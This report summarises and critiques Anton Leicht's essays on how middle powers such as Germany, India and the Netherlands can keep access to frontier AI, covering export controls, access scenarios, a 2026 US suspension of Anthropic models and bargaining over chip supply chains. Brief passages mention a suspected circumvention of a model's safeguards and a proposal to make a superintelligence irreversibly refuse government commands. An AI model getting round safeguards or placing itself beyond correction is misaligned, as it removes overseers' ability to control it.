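# Anton Leicht's essays on how middle powers should navigate the AGI race

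## Who Anton Leicht is, what a middle power is, and how chip exports are controlled

Anton Leicht is a policy researcher who writes about what large economies other than the United States and China, such as Germany, Japan, India and Britain, should do as artificial intelligence advances. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and many people in both countries describe the contest as a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Leicht asks how the other economies can keep access to the technology and what they could offer in return.

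Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. His Carnegie profile, *Anton Leicht*, lists earlier work in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU, a master's degree from the London School of Economics, and a doctoral dissertation, submitted at Bayreuth, on democratic oversight of AI agents. In March 2025 he was also writing for the German think tank KIRA. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI security institute"), Fox and Leicht (2025) complained that Germany and Italy were still outside the international network of such institutes. Most of his work on middle powers appears in his Substack newsletter, Threading the Needle.

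Leicht's main essays on the subject are these:

- Around the turn of 2024–2025: *High Stakes for Middle Powers*, on why German AI policy deserves more attention. It carries no date, but Leicht looks ahead in it to Germany's February 2025 election and to the incoming Trump administration.
- 9 January 2025: *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, on how political debates over inequality, misuse and sovereignty will change as AI models need more computing power each time someone uses them.
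- 23 January 2025: *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, where Leicht first proposes trading on scarce industrial capacities.
- 17 June 2025: *The Awareness Gap*, on governments that underestimate AI.
- 23 July 2025: *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, in the online magazine AI Frontiers.
- 29 October 2025: *When Should Nations Sell Their Data?*
- 17 December 2025: *Forging a Pax Silica*, where Leicht asks whether technological leverage could rebuild the Western alliance.
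- 6 February 2026: *Import Imperatives*, Leicht's case for buying frontier AI from abroad.
- 13 February 2026: *The Race Worth Winning*, a Carnegie paper with the policy writer Dean W. Ball, on adopting AI faster than others do.
- 3 March 2026: *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*
- 13 May 2026: *Cut Off*, a warning that access to the best models would soon be scarce and selective.
- By mid-June 2026: *The Moonshot*, on a coalition of democracies that would build a frontier model of its own.
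- By October 2026: *Alliance Engine*, on Europe's industrial AI. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacked it on 19 October.

### What the terms mean

Leicht defines AI middle powers as advanced economies "with no strong independent standing in AI". As a rough proxy, he offers the G20 without the US and China, with Britain as the foremost member. This group includes Russia, an unlikely candidate for the bargains with Washington that he has in mind. It also leaves out several of his best examples (the Netherlands, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore, and the United Arab Emirates), which are not G20 members in their own right.

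A Brookings paper on middle powers lists "Europe" as one of them, next to Japan, but Leicht mostly uses the term for national governments. In *High Stakes for Middle Powers* he doubts that Brussels will lead on frontier AI. He argues that national governments will not share security secrets with it and will want direct control once AI becomes a contested political issue, and that some already think the EU has regulated badly. The distinction matters for the rest of this report because Germany alone has much less to bargain with than the whole bloc.

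Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. A developer makes a model by training it, which is an enormous calculation that sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. Each later use of the model is called inference and also takes computing power. Compute means the chips and data centres needed for training and inference. A fast follower is a developer that stays some months behind the frontier by reproducing what the leaders have done, sometimes through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

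Until late 2024 few politicians had reason to care about the difference between training and inference. Training was expensive and inference was cheap, so anyone with $20 a month could use the best model in the world. A country without large data centres could leave the training to others, then run free models or buy access at competitive prices. OpenAI's o1, released in autumn 2024, changed this. Reasoning models like o1 give better answers when they use more computation on each question, and the top subscription rose to $200 a month. Leicht concluded that a country gains little by importing a model without having the chips to run it. He observes that governments can't stockpile AI as they do oil, because there are "no strategic intelligence reserves".

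The argument is about independence more than about using AI. A firm in Lisbon can use a model in a Virginia data centre without owning any chips, but then both the model and the hardware are subject to American law.

### The chip rules

American firms, especially Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so US export rules affect buyers around the world. The first broad controls, in October 2022, required licences for exports of these chips to China. A year later the Commerce Department extended the requirement to some forty other countries, including the Gulf states, largely to stop chips reaching China through third parties. Close allies could still buy the chips freely.

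On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence for exports of advanced chips to any country in the world, and then granted exemptions according to a country's tier. The rule and the White House fact sheet that came with it set these terms:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
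|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and 18 partners, among them Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany, France and the Netherlands | No national cap |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and the UAE | About 50,000 top-end chips per country through 2027, or double that with a government-to-government agreement; orders below roughly 1,700 chips did not count |
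| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under US arms embargoes | Practically none |

Companies could avoid the tier 2 cap by qualifying for special status. An approved cloud provider from a tier 1 country could place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any single tier 2 country, and an approved local company could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years. Both had to meet American security standards. The framework also put controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

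Fifty thousand chips is about half the number that Elon Musk's company xAI had in one data centre in Memphis by the end of 2024. The bigger problem for the EU was that the tiers split its members, with ten in tier 1 and seventeen in tier 2. The European Commission was planning AI "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. France or Germany could have hosted one freely, but Poland, a NATO member with one of the alliance's highest rates of defence spending, would have needed an agreement with Washington or an operator that Washington had approved. Leicht makes the same point about joint European projects, which would have involved countries in both tiers.

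The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department said the rule burdened American companies and insulted the dozens of countries it had put in the second tier. Leicht names a more immediate motive, a chip deal with the UAE that the framework would have ruled out. He also sees a change in strategy, since Biden's officials wanted to win by restricting exports, while some of Trump's would rather win by selling American AI as widely as possible.

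The withdrawal let most allies buy chips without a special licence again, as they had in 2023. The Commerce Department promised a replacement rule. In June 2025 Leicht noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had mentioned in passing that exports might flow more easily if American firms ran the data centres. In July President Trump ordered the department to promote exports of complete American packages of chips, models and software.

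Policy towards China also changed repeatedly in the same period. In April 2025 the administration imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, then reversed course within months, as Brookings recounts. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review such sales case by case. It had still not issued a new system of tiers for other countries. In June 2026 the government went beyond chips and issued an export-control directive on the models of the American developer Anthropic. Since the framework's withdrawal, allies have therefore had to follow separate decisions about one chip, one buyer or one company's models, and such decisions can be reversed within months, as the one on the H20 was.

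### Three dependencies

Leicht bases his advice to middle powers on the claim that they depend on others for growth, for a share in AI's benefits, and for safety. He opens the *Roadmap* with these three points, which he presents as a summary of a recent argument. He most likely means *High Stakes for Middle Powers*, which makes the points about benefits and safety but not quite the one about growth. On growth, he says only that Germany's industrial economy might be well suited to using AI.

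The *Roadmap* argues that growth depends on finding a niche. Leicht expects AI to enrich some sectors and places and ruin others, as earlier technologies did: "In 1820, you probably don't want to be a weavers' town." Handloom weavers prospered for a while because machine-spun yarn was cheap, until the power loom replaced them. A country that buys cheap AI today could likewise prosper for a few years and then have nothing left to sell.

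A niche also gives AI companies a reason to serve the country. Complying with local rules and adapting products costs money, and Leicht thinks a developer may not bother where no profitable industry uses its systems. He allows that a big consumer market might be reason enough, as the EU's long was, though he believes the EU market has begun to lose its influence on technology firms. This is the weakest of the three claims, because serving one more country costs a developer little when it has spare computing power. The claim is much stronger when inference is scarce and every new customer displaces another.

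Whether a country shares in the benefits of AI depends on its compute and its foreign policy. Leicht points out that Americans will get American models by default because companies release them in the US. For Germans to get the same models, Germany has to avoid a rupture with Washington, avoid regulating the products out of its market, and stay rich enough to pay for them. If it wants to run the models at home, it also needs chips, and under the diffusion framework the US government would have decided how many a country could have.

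The safety dependency is about defence. If attackers use AI to break into networks or design weapons, defenders will need AI of nearly the same strength, and only American and Chinese developers are likely to have it. Allies cannot be sure that the US would share it. Leicht cites an essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, that treats even the inclusion of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as highly uncertain. In January 2025 he conceded that the obvious security uses of AI had not yet appeared, so this part of his case was a forecast. The directive on Anthropic's models came seventeen months later.

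### The awareness gap

In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht complains that most governments do not closely watch decisions made in Washington, even when their countries' prospects depend on them. His main example is the diffusion framework. He argues that a government that expected AI to transform its economy would have fought over its tier, yet the rule "drew no meaningful public reaction" and got little attention from top leaders in the affected countries. His one exception is the UAE, whose rulers saw that they had money for chips and energy to run them, and bargained until the rules changed.

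The claim that there was "no meaningful public reaction" is too strong. On the day the framework came out, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, publicly objected to the limits on some EU states and said they had raised the matter with Washington. Silence is also weak evidence of ignorance, because a government could have guessed that the next president would scrap the rule, in which case doing nothing did it no harm. Leicht's argument about what governments build is stronger. He estimates that for every data centre or programme a middle power announces, the great powers plan about five, so a country can keep building and still fall behind.

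Leicht gives several reasons for the inattention, some of them from his time in German politics. He says officials and members of parliament in Berlin treat AI as a promising future technology, as a digital issue like social media, or as a threat to civil liberties. Each camp claims the subject, and hardly anyone treats recent progress as a separate issue. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, lobbyists nearly persuaded the German government to derail the law to protect a domestic frontier-model industry that, in his judgement, did not exist. Many European policymakers also told him that warnings from visiting heads of AI companies had left them more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch.

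Leicht mostly fears what governments will do once they notice, late and with few options left. They may turn to China, which has experience supplying infrastructure to countries in a hurry, on terms that bind them for decades. He cites as a precedent the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and power plants abroad. Or they may try to hold AI back. The Netherlands could stop exports of the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, a large group of countries could regulate AI heavily enough to cut into developers' revenue, and a desperate state might even sabotage data centres.

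In the bleakest scenario, AI damages a middle power's public finances by taking over office work that firms can easily move across borders. The US can tax the AI companies and pay the people who lose their jobs. A middle power loses the jobs and the income tax, cannot easily tax a company in California, and may not have adopted enough AI to benefit from lower prices. Leicht's comparison to Weimar Germany does more to alarm than to support his case, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

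Leicht argues that Americans should care whether their allies understand AI, because a government that does not see what AI access is worth will not make lasting concessions to get it. He compares negotiating with such a government to going back to 2015 to sell Nvidia shares. He wants the US government to brief its allies through diplomatic and security channels, which they trust more than they trust companies.

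Leicht changed his mind within months about whether a shock would push middle powers to act. In *High Stakes for Middle Powers*, he was confident that a wake-up call would come and thought policy work was best spent getting people and proposals ready for it. In a June 2025 essay, he instead expected middle powers to lose ground too slowly to make alarming news in any one month. He also named limits on who may use American models as an obvious next step for US policy, though he did not think the Trump administration was much inclined to take it yet.

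## Three worlds that middle powers might face

A country that depends on American or Chinese AI cannot plan well until it knows what those two governments want from the technology, and in July 2025 neither had decided. Leicht starts from this uncertainty in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, the newsletter version of his AI Frontiers article on neutrality. He argues that officials in both capitals talk about winning the AI race but disagree among themselves about what winning would mean.

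Some see AI as a weapon. On this view, if AI can decide a war, for instance by breaking into an enemy's networks, a government should build it first and keep it from nearly everyone, including allies. An ally might let chips reach a rival, or run a data centre that the rival's spies can enter.

Others see AI as something like oil. On this view, a country wins by selling as much AI as it can and using the revenue to build up its power. Leicht finds this thinking in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. He suspects that it also motivates China to give away models close to the frontier, which cuts into American sales. A government that thinks this way rarely stops supplying AI altogether.

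A third school wants to build spheres of influence by selling AI on the condition that buyers hand over resources or factory capacity and stay away from the seller's rival. Leicht places both Biden's diffusion framework and China's Belt and Road Initiative in this school. In 2025 China was behind in both chips and models, so it had little to withhold.

Which policy makes sense also depends on facts about the technology that were unclear in 2025 and mostly still are:

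- **Military usefulness.** An army can use a secret model. A model that mainly speeds up research and manufacturing creates value only when many firms use it, and secrecy gets in the way of that.
- **The gap between the frontier and its followers.** Leicht put DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of free models, about half a year behind the best American systems. If followers can copy a restricted model within months, restricting it achieves little. He adds that danger could widen the gap, because China might stop publishing models that are too easy to misuse.
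- **Chip scarcity.** Export controls work only while buyers cannot get good chips elsewhere. The 2025 buildout of chips from Nvidia's competitors came to nearly a tenth of all the AI chips added in 2024, but at the top end Nvidia had no real competitor.

### What each world demands

Leicht describes three worlds that could result. India is a useful example for all three, because he cites it as a country that balances between the great powers and Biden's officials had put it in their second tier.

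In the **securitised world**, both great powers share their best models and chips only with trusted partners. A middle power must pick a patron, become so embedded in its supply chains or alliances that cutting the country off would hurt the patron, and show that it can keep secrets, with hardened data centres and strictly enforced export rules. Leicht compares this to membership of the Five Eyes. India would find it hard. It has no defence pact with the United States and buys weapons from Russia, and its huge market counts for less when the seller cares more about leaks than about sales. A country that fails has to work with old models while others move ahead. A country that succeeds becomes a junior partner. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that such a partner has little room for manoeuvre when its patron's priorities change, and may have to adopt the patron's standards and values.

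In the **mercantilist world**, anyone who can pay can buy AI models. A middle power needs a source of income that survives AI, such as useful data, natural resources, a place in the chip supply chain or an industry that uses AI especially well. Leicht thinks this might be the most stable of the three worlds and a fairly equal one. India could carry on as it has in recent years, staying on tolerable terms with China while its economy grows closer to American technology firms. But India earns a large part of its export income from software and office services, and Leicht expects AI to disrupt skilled digital work more than almost anything else. A country that lost its main source of income could be unable to afford the models, even if all of them were for sale.

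In the **world of clashing doctrines**, the United States restricts access to its models to protect its lead, while China, unable to catch up, competes on price and openness. Leicht considers this the hardest world for a middle power. India, for example, could take the cheap Chinese models despite its border dispute with Beijing, but it might not get a second chance if the restricted American ones then proved decisive for cyber defence or industry. It could instead pay whatever Washington asks for the better models, but it would have given up money and independence for very little if the gap turned out not to matter.

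Leicht's scheme is incomplete because none of the three worlds is based on spheres of influence, one of his three ideas of victory and, he thinks, the one behind Biden's policy. The securitised world covers part of this idea, since both involve a circle of favoured partners. But a patron worried about leaks wants better security from those partners, while one building a bloc may want a mineral deal or a military base.

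### How access could close

By May 2026 Leicht was much more certain about which world was coming. In early April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected companies, so that they could repair their systems first. *Cut Off* describes officials in allied capitals scrolling through the list of partners and finding only US corporations. OpenAI then limited the release of a similar model. Leicht concludes that three pressures will make access to frontier AI scarce, and that each will make the others worse.

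A developer with a dangerous model has good security reasons to let defenders use it before the public does. It also wants to stop competitors from distilling its models, because it cannot recover its costs if they copy each one within six months. Both require identity checks and lists of approved customers.

The second pressure is a shortage of computing power. Microsoft had good reason to sell its software to every country because another copy cost it almost nothing, but each use of a frontier model takes up chips, and developers have repeatedly run short of them. Anthropic was so short that it looked for spare capacity at data centres used by its rivals, including xAI. Leicht thinks falling costs do not solve this, because last year's model gets cheaper while the newest one keeps getting more expensive to run. A developer that can already sell everything it produces loses little by not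 serving a foreign customer who brings extra legal work and security worries.

Once US officials help decide who is safe enough to use a model, they can use the same power for other ends. Leicht imagines the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying service, wanting to see which software flaws a new model can find before the software's owners fix them. He also expects that an administration that links trade, intelligence and technology in its negotiations will eventually include AI access too.

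A new model would then reach its users in roughly this order:

1. US national security agencies, which might delay it or use it themselves.
2. Trusted defenders, meaning American firms and perhaps a few foreign ones.
3. Companies that have passed strict identity and security checks.
4. Everyone else, through limited products such as chatbots and coding tools.
5. Everyone, without such limits, but only once the next model has entered the same queue.

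Leicht's point about computing power is the most open to doubt. He calls access "a zero-sum game", which is true in a given month, when the stock of chips is fixed, but not over several years, when more capacity can be built, as his own call for more data centres implies. A foreign bank that pays the same price as an American one is also just as good a customer. His argument therefore holds only if foreigners will be outbid or Washington will put Americans first. He cites the GAIN Act, a proposal to give American buyers first refusal on American chips, as a sign that Washington might do so.

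### What happened in 2026

Events soon tested the forecast. In late spring, Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, as Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) recount in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. On 9 June the company released two new models built on the same system. The general public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer.

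Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the order to a suspected way around Fable's safeguards. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

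Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in the Mythos programme had to wait while the company discussed their access with officials, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

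The return had conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, but Washington later dropped that restriction.

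On 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 for immediate general use. It invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model.

Leicht's predicted order of access was therefore partly right. American agencies and companies got access first in June, and foreign partners got it later. But most users got the newest model with its most dangerous abilities blocked, rather than waiting months for an older one, so users differed mainly in which abilities they could use. Some rationing of the kind he expected also occurred. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to pay for it separately.

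Chinese developers kept supplying alternatives. Anthropic found in tests that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws that had led to the June order and produce the same demonstration of an attack. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview that Tom Reed recorded a week after the order, Leicht put open models about four months behind the frontier. That is less than the half year he had estimated for DeepSeek in 2025, although he expected the gap to grow as developers hid more of their work. In November the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on a laptop, where no foreign government could switch it off.

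Of Leicht's three worlds, 2026 looks most like the one of clashing doctrines, with American restrictions on one side and freely available Chinese models on the other. The American side fits poorly, because the administration that wanted to sell American AI everywhere also cut off every foreigner in an afternoon, then restored their access eighteen days later. On the day it lifted the controls, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Middle powers can buy nearly everything for now, but they cannot count on keeping it.

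For example, Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest IT companies, has a partnership with Anthropic to give Claude models to 50,000 employees. Another order like June's would leave those employees with older models. That would be a nuisance for eighteen days, but over a year the company could lose contracts if American competitors kept the newest models.

Some countries also continue to hedge. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes Kazakhstan taking investment from both sides while in a "very precarious spot". The balancing that Leicht associates with a mercantilist world evidently also happens in a more hostile one, where it is riskier.

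### Carnegie's four scenarios

Leicht's Carnegie colleagues Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy instead sort the future by only two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Their four scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. One company or a small group takes a clear lead, developers learn to block distillation, and American chip controls hold China back. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict the best models, and the authors cite *Cut Off* for the resulting divide between countries with and without access.

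The frontier premium is the same idea as Leicht's capability gap. The paper usefully adds the speed of progress, because a four-month lag matters little when models improve slowly and a great deal when they improve fast. But it leaves out what the great powers want. It treats restriction mostly as a result of the technology, whereas Leicht treats it as a choice that governments are still arguing about.

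The June order supports Leicht's view on this point. Washington cut off access to a model because of an ability that, according to Anthropic, several weaker models also had, including a Chinese one. The small gap did not prevent the restriction, though it may help explain why the restriction ended so quickly. A government that planned only around the two technical variables would have been surprised by the order.

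The two schemes lead to similar advice. The Carnegie authors recommend holding a part of the supply chain that the US cannot easily replace, which they think would pay off in almost every scenario. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) instead emphasizes cooperation, arguing that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

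### The world Leicht discounts

All these scenarios assume that the race continues. Countries might instead agree on common limits, which would make access to frontier AI matter less. Leicht has argued since March 2025 that middle powers should not plan on such an agreement.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht distinguishes agreements that governments make before a danger appears from those they make in response to one. He considers the first kind nearly impossible for AI. The United States can regulate its own developers without foreign help, so it has nothing to gain from a treaty. Any country that joined a Chinese proposal would look suspect in Washington. Checking compliance would mean showing outsiders how models are trained, just as both powers are learning to guard that information. Middle powers have little to bargain with, and the two leading powers may see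 their proposals as a ploy to catch up.

Timing is a further obstacle, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on product rules, but when AI became a major economic issue, senior politicians reopened what officials had agreed. Leicht expects the same to happen in any long treaty negotiation.

He therefore expects narrow deals made in a hurry after something has gone wrong, such as a cyberattack, an engineered disease or an arms race that has become too expensive. His models are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came when Britain could no longer afford to compete, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. He wants experts to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt quickly in a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that real coordination may come only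 when a crisis makes inaction more damaging.

Prevention has a better historical record than this suggests. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, before either had stationed any there. But a similar agreement on AI would require both great powers to give up something they badly want, which the 1967 treaty did not.

In the June interview, Leicht added that even if the US and China slowed down equally, the effects on them would differ. The US strategy depends on reaching AGI, while China would use the time to catch up in chipmaking. He preferred a narrower ban on closed loops in which AI systems improve their successors, because governments could hardly monitor such loops.

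In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower AI development. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that this would require a shared standard, a way to check compliance, and a government willing to enforce the standard and eventually extend it abroad. President Trump was not interested, and China's foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see serious dangers in their own models. So far the episode fits Leicht's forecast, since accidents led to calls for limits but were not severe enough to bring about an agreement.

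### National interest and its critics

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht takes the argument further, addressing people who work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Many of them hope to use European or British law, or a UN agreement, to change how American companies build their models. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is well made, but doubts that the EU could enforce it once it became a real burden, because a developer would ask the White House for help. Such rules work best when few politicians are paying attention to them, and many were doing so by 2026.

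He also thinks the attempt does damage, because American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as a European import, and governments in middle powers come to distrust advisers who would use national bargaining power for a global cause. He wants those advisers to help their own countries withstand AI-assisted attacks, avoid mass poverty and plan for access to AI. A country that became strong this way might later gain some influence over how others build AI.

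A Canadian reader summarised the essay in *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety. The reader was relieved by the essay, having seen no way to contribute except by getting a scarce job at an American organisation.

Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, partly agreed with Leicht. Nigerian officials hear talk of human extinction as someone else's problem, Oladimeji wrote, but they respond at once to the fear of a second economic colonisation. But Oladimeji argued that national and global aims support each other, because an official who understands how people misuse AI can both protect Nigerians and contribute to international negotiations. Oladimeji also objected that Leicht's advice assumes a country has enough influence for others to notice its interests. Nigeria, with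 some 220 million people, has almost no say in making AI rules and has to gain one before it can choose a strategy.

That second objection exposes a real limit. Leicht himself says low-income countries will have very little leverage, and he offers no plan for them in any of his three worlds. The first objection is less damaging, because he also expects work on national resilience to reduce global risks. He and Oladimeji differ mainly over whether international forums are worth the effort.

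Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published a bolder plan in May 2026. It assumes that American companies will build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that the US might then produce 99 per cent of the world's output. The author advises middle powers not to build their own frontier models and, like Leicht, wants them to secure access to American ones. Access might be enough to keep them prosperous, because AI creates value only when combined with factories, expertise and workers, most of which are outside the US.

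The difference is that middle powers would back the request with a threat. If Washington refused access, they would turn to China and offer it the chips and chipmaking machines they now supply to the US side. Leicht fears that unprepared countries will drift towards China, while Forethought proposes that they prepare the move and announce it. Later, allies might even demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the US broke its word.

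The threat is hard to make believable. China would have to be willing to share its best models, and a country that switched would still face attackers equipped with better American ones. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, can hardly threaten to side with a government that claims its territory. The proposal to hold data centres hostage resembles one from the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI. Leicht rejected that proposal in January, arguing that it offered no way to back down and rewarded any member that broke with the others.

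In case leverage runs out, Forethought adds a second stage. Middle powers would insist that superintelligence itself refuse to help any government crush them. The author thinks the US might accept this because it could still grow as rich as it liked. But the promise would offer little protection if American leaders could undo it by retraining the system, and making it irreversible would mean handing military and political power to an AI permanently. The author admits that this might "seem insane" to Americans, and that outsiders could hardly verify it. Another problem is that middle powers have the most leverage early on, when few of their governments believe that superintelligence is coming.

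## What middle powers can trade

Leicht's *Roadmap* had already suggested in January 2025 where middle powers could find bargaining power. It advises them to stay out of the race to build models, buy enough computing power to run the most important AI systems at home, and put the rest of their effort into things that become scarce when intelligence becomes cheap.

### Bottlenecks

Leicht starts from the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that when intelligence becomes abundant, the other constraints on a system matter more. If an AI system can propose a thousand new drugs in a week and laboratories can test only ten, another laboratory is worth more than a better AI system. Leicht calls such scarce inputs bottlenecks, and most of them are physical. He warns against relying on office services, which AI can replace and firms can move to the US at little cost.

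His next premise is that middle powers already hold many of these inputs:

| Scarce input | What it is for | Leicht's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the machines that make them | Training and running models | Taiwan, the Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeding data to AI chips fast enough | South Korea |
| Industrial and strategic data | Teaching models what the public internet does not contain | Israel, Singapore |
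| Robotics | Letting AI act in the physical world | South Korea, Japan |
| Factories | Turning designs into machines, medicines and weapons | Germany, Japan, Italy, India |

The US must also be unable to replace these inputs quickly. Leicht thinks this is the case because the AI race takes so much American effort that the country is unlikely to outbuild its allies' industry at the same time. If these conditions hold, Germany or Japan could offer factories ready for American AI, and the Netherlands could offer fuller access to chipmaking equipment, in exchange for chips, models and protection against AI-assisted attacks. Leicht wants the allies to start early, borrowing money if necessary, because he expects the terms to worsen as AI grows more important.

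A country can go on trading some inputs for longer than others. Its factories can stop deliveries at any time, but it cannot take back data it has already handed over.

Leicht distinguishes between an economic contribution, which gives AI companies a reason to serve a country and gives the country money to pay them, and strategic leverage, which gives the American government a reason not to cut the country off even when it treats AI as a weapon. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 essay for the magazine Asterisk, he also counts tourism, health care and craft goods as possible bottlenecks, because they become relatively more expensive as machines make other things cheaper. Greece could earn a living from tourism, but the threat of losing access to it would not persuade an American official to drop a restriction on AI exports. A contribution might therefore be enough in Leicht's mercantilist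 world, but a country needs leverage in the securitised one.

The plan also has a political advantage. Germany would get better at what it already does, which pleases powerful companies and worried factory workers, and it would still have better factories if AI disappoints.

### What an ally's factories add

Leicht thinks AI will probably be a "force multiplier" that makes existing laboratories, armies and factories more productive, and he doubts that either great power will win the race by building a single system that can, say, take over its rival's infrastructure. If he is right, a country's strength depends both on how good its AI is and on how much industry it has to use it in.

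Suppose, for illustration, that the US has an industrial base of 100 units and China has 150, and that American AI triples output while Chinese AI doubles it.

| Illustration | Industrial base | AI multiplier | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| US alone | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| US with allies that have 50 units | 150 | 3 | 450 |
| US alone, with much better AI | 100 | 4.5 | 450 |
| US alone, after doubling its own base | 200 | 3 | 600 |

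In this example, America's better AI only offsets China's larger industry. Adding the allies' factories puts America ahead, by as much as a 50 per cent improvement in its AI would. The allies also gain. If the best AI they could get elsewhere multiplied output by 1.5, their factories would produce 75 units with it and 150 with American models. The two sides can divide the extra 75 units, but the arithmetic doesn't determine each side's share.

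The last row shows how the argument can fail. If AI helps the US double its own industrial base quickly, the US no longer needs the allies to get ahead. The US could also build another 50 units itself, so an ally cannot charge more for its help than the US would spend on building them plus what it would lose by waiting.

Leicht gives two replies to this objection. The first is that comparative advantage has a long history, with countries gaining by specialising even when one of them is better at everything. The second is that no sensible American official would risk losing a close race by counting on AI to expand industry in time. The second reply is better because comparative advantage explains why trade would continue, but a country can keep trading while its income and influence shrink.

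The multiplier also fits factories better than it fits chipmaking machines. If Germany withdrew from a bargain, the US would lose only Germany's share of the total, but if deliveries of the most advanced chipmaking machines stopped, nobody could expand production of the best chips for long. The Netherlands should therefore have far more leverage than its size suggests.

### The ASML record

The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. But the Netherlands has mostly made concessions in its talks with Washington.

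Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked ASML from selling EUV machines to China. In January 2023 it agreed to restrict some less advanced machines as well, and that September it began requiring export licences for them. Washington then extended its own rules to still older models. It could do so because the machines contain American parts, and ASML makes its light sources in San Diego. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of those older models, and in December Washington exempted it from a new rule on foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The Dutch regained formal control over their exports by agreeing to restrict roughly what the Americans wanted.

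China's share of ASML's sales fell from about 49 per cent at its 2024 peak to 19 per cent in early 2026, according to Tarry Singh's *Synaptic*, an online guide to AI. Singh blames the fall on a foreign-policy decision that Europe "did not make and could not veto". Measuring from the peak exaggerates the damage, because China's share was only about 14 per cent in 2022, before Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy ahead of export controls.

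It is harder to find anything the Dutch gained in access to AI. The diffusion framework put them in its top tier, but also included Ireland and Finland, which have no company comparable to ASML. When Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Dutch users lost access too.

Still, the talks were about what ASML could sell to China, so they are weak evidence of what the Dutch could get if they bargained for AI. A threat to stop exports would be hard to carry out. Stopping them would hurt ASML's best customers, the machines already in factories would keep running for some time, and Washington could withhold American parts.

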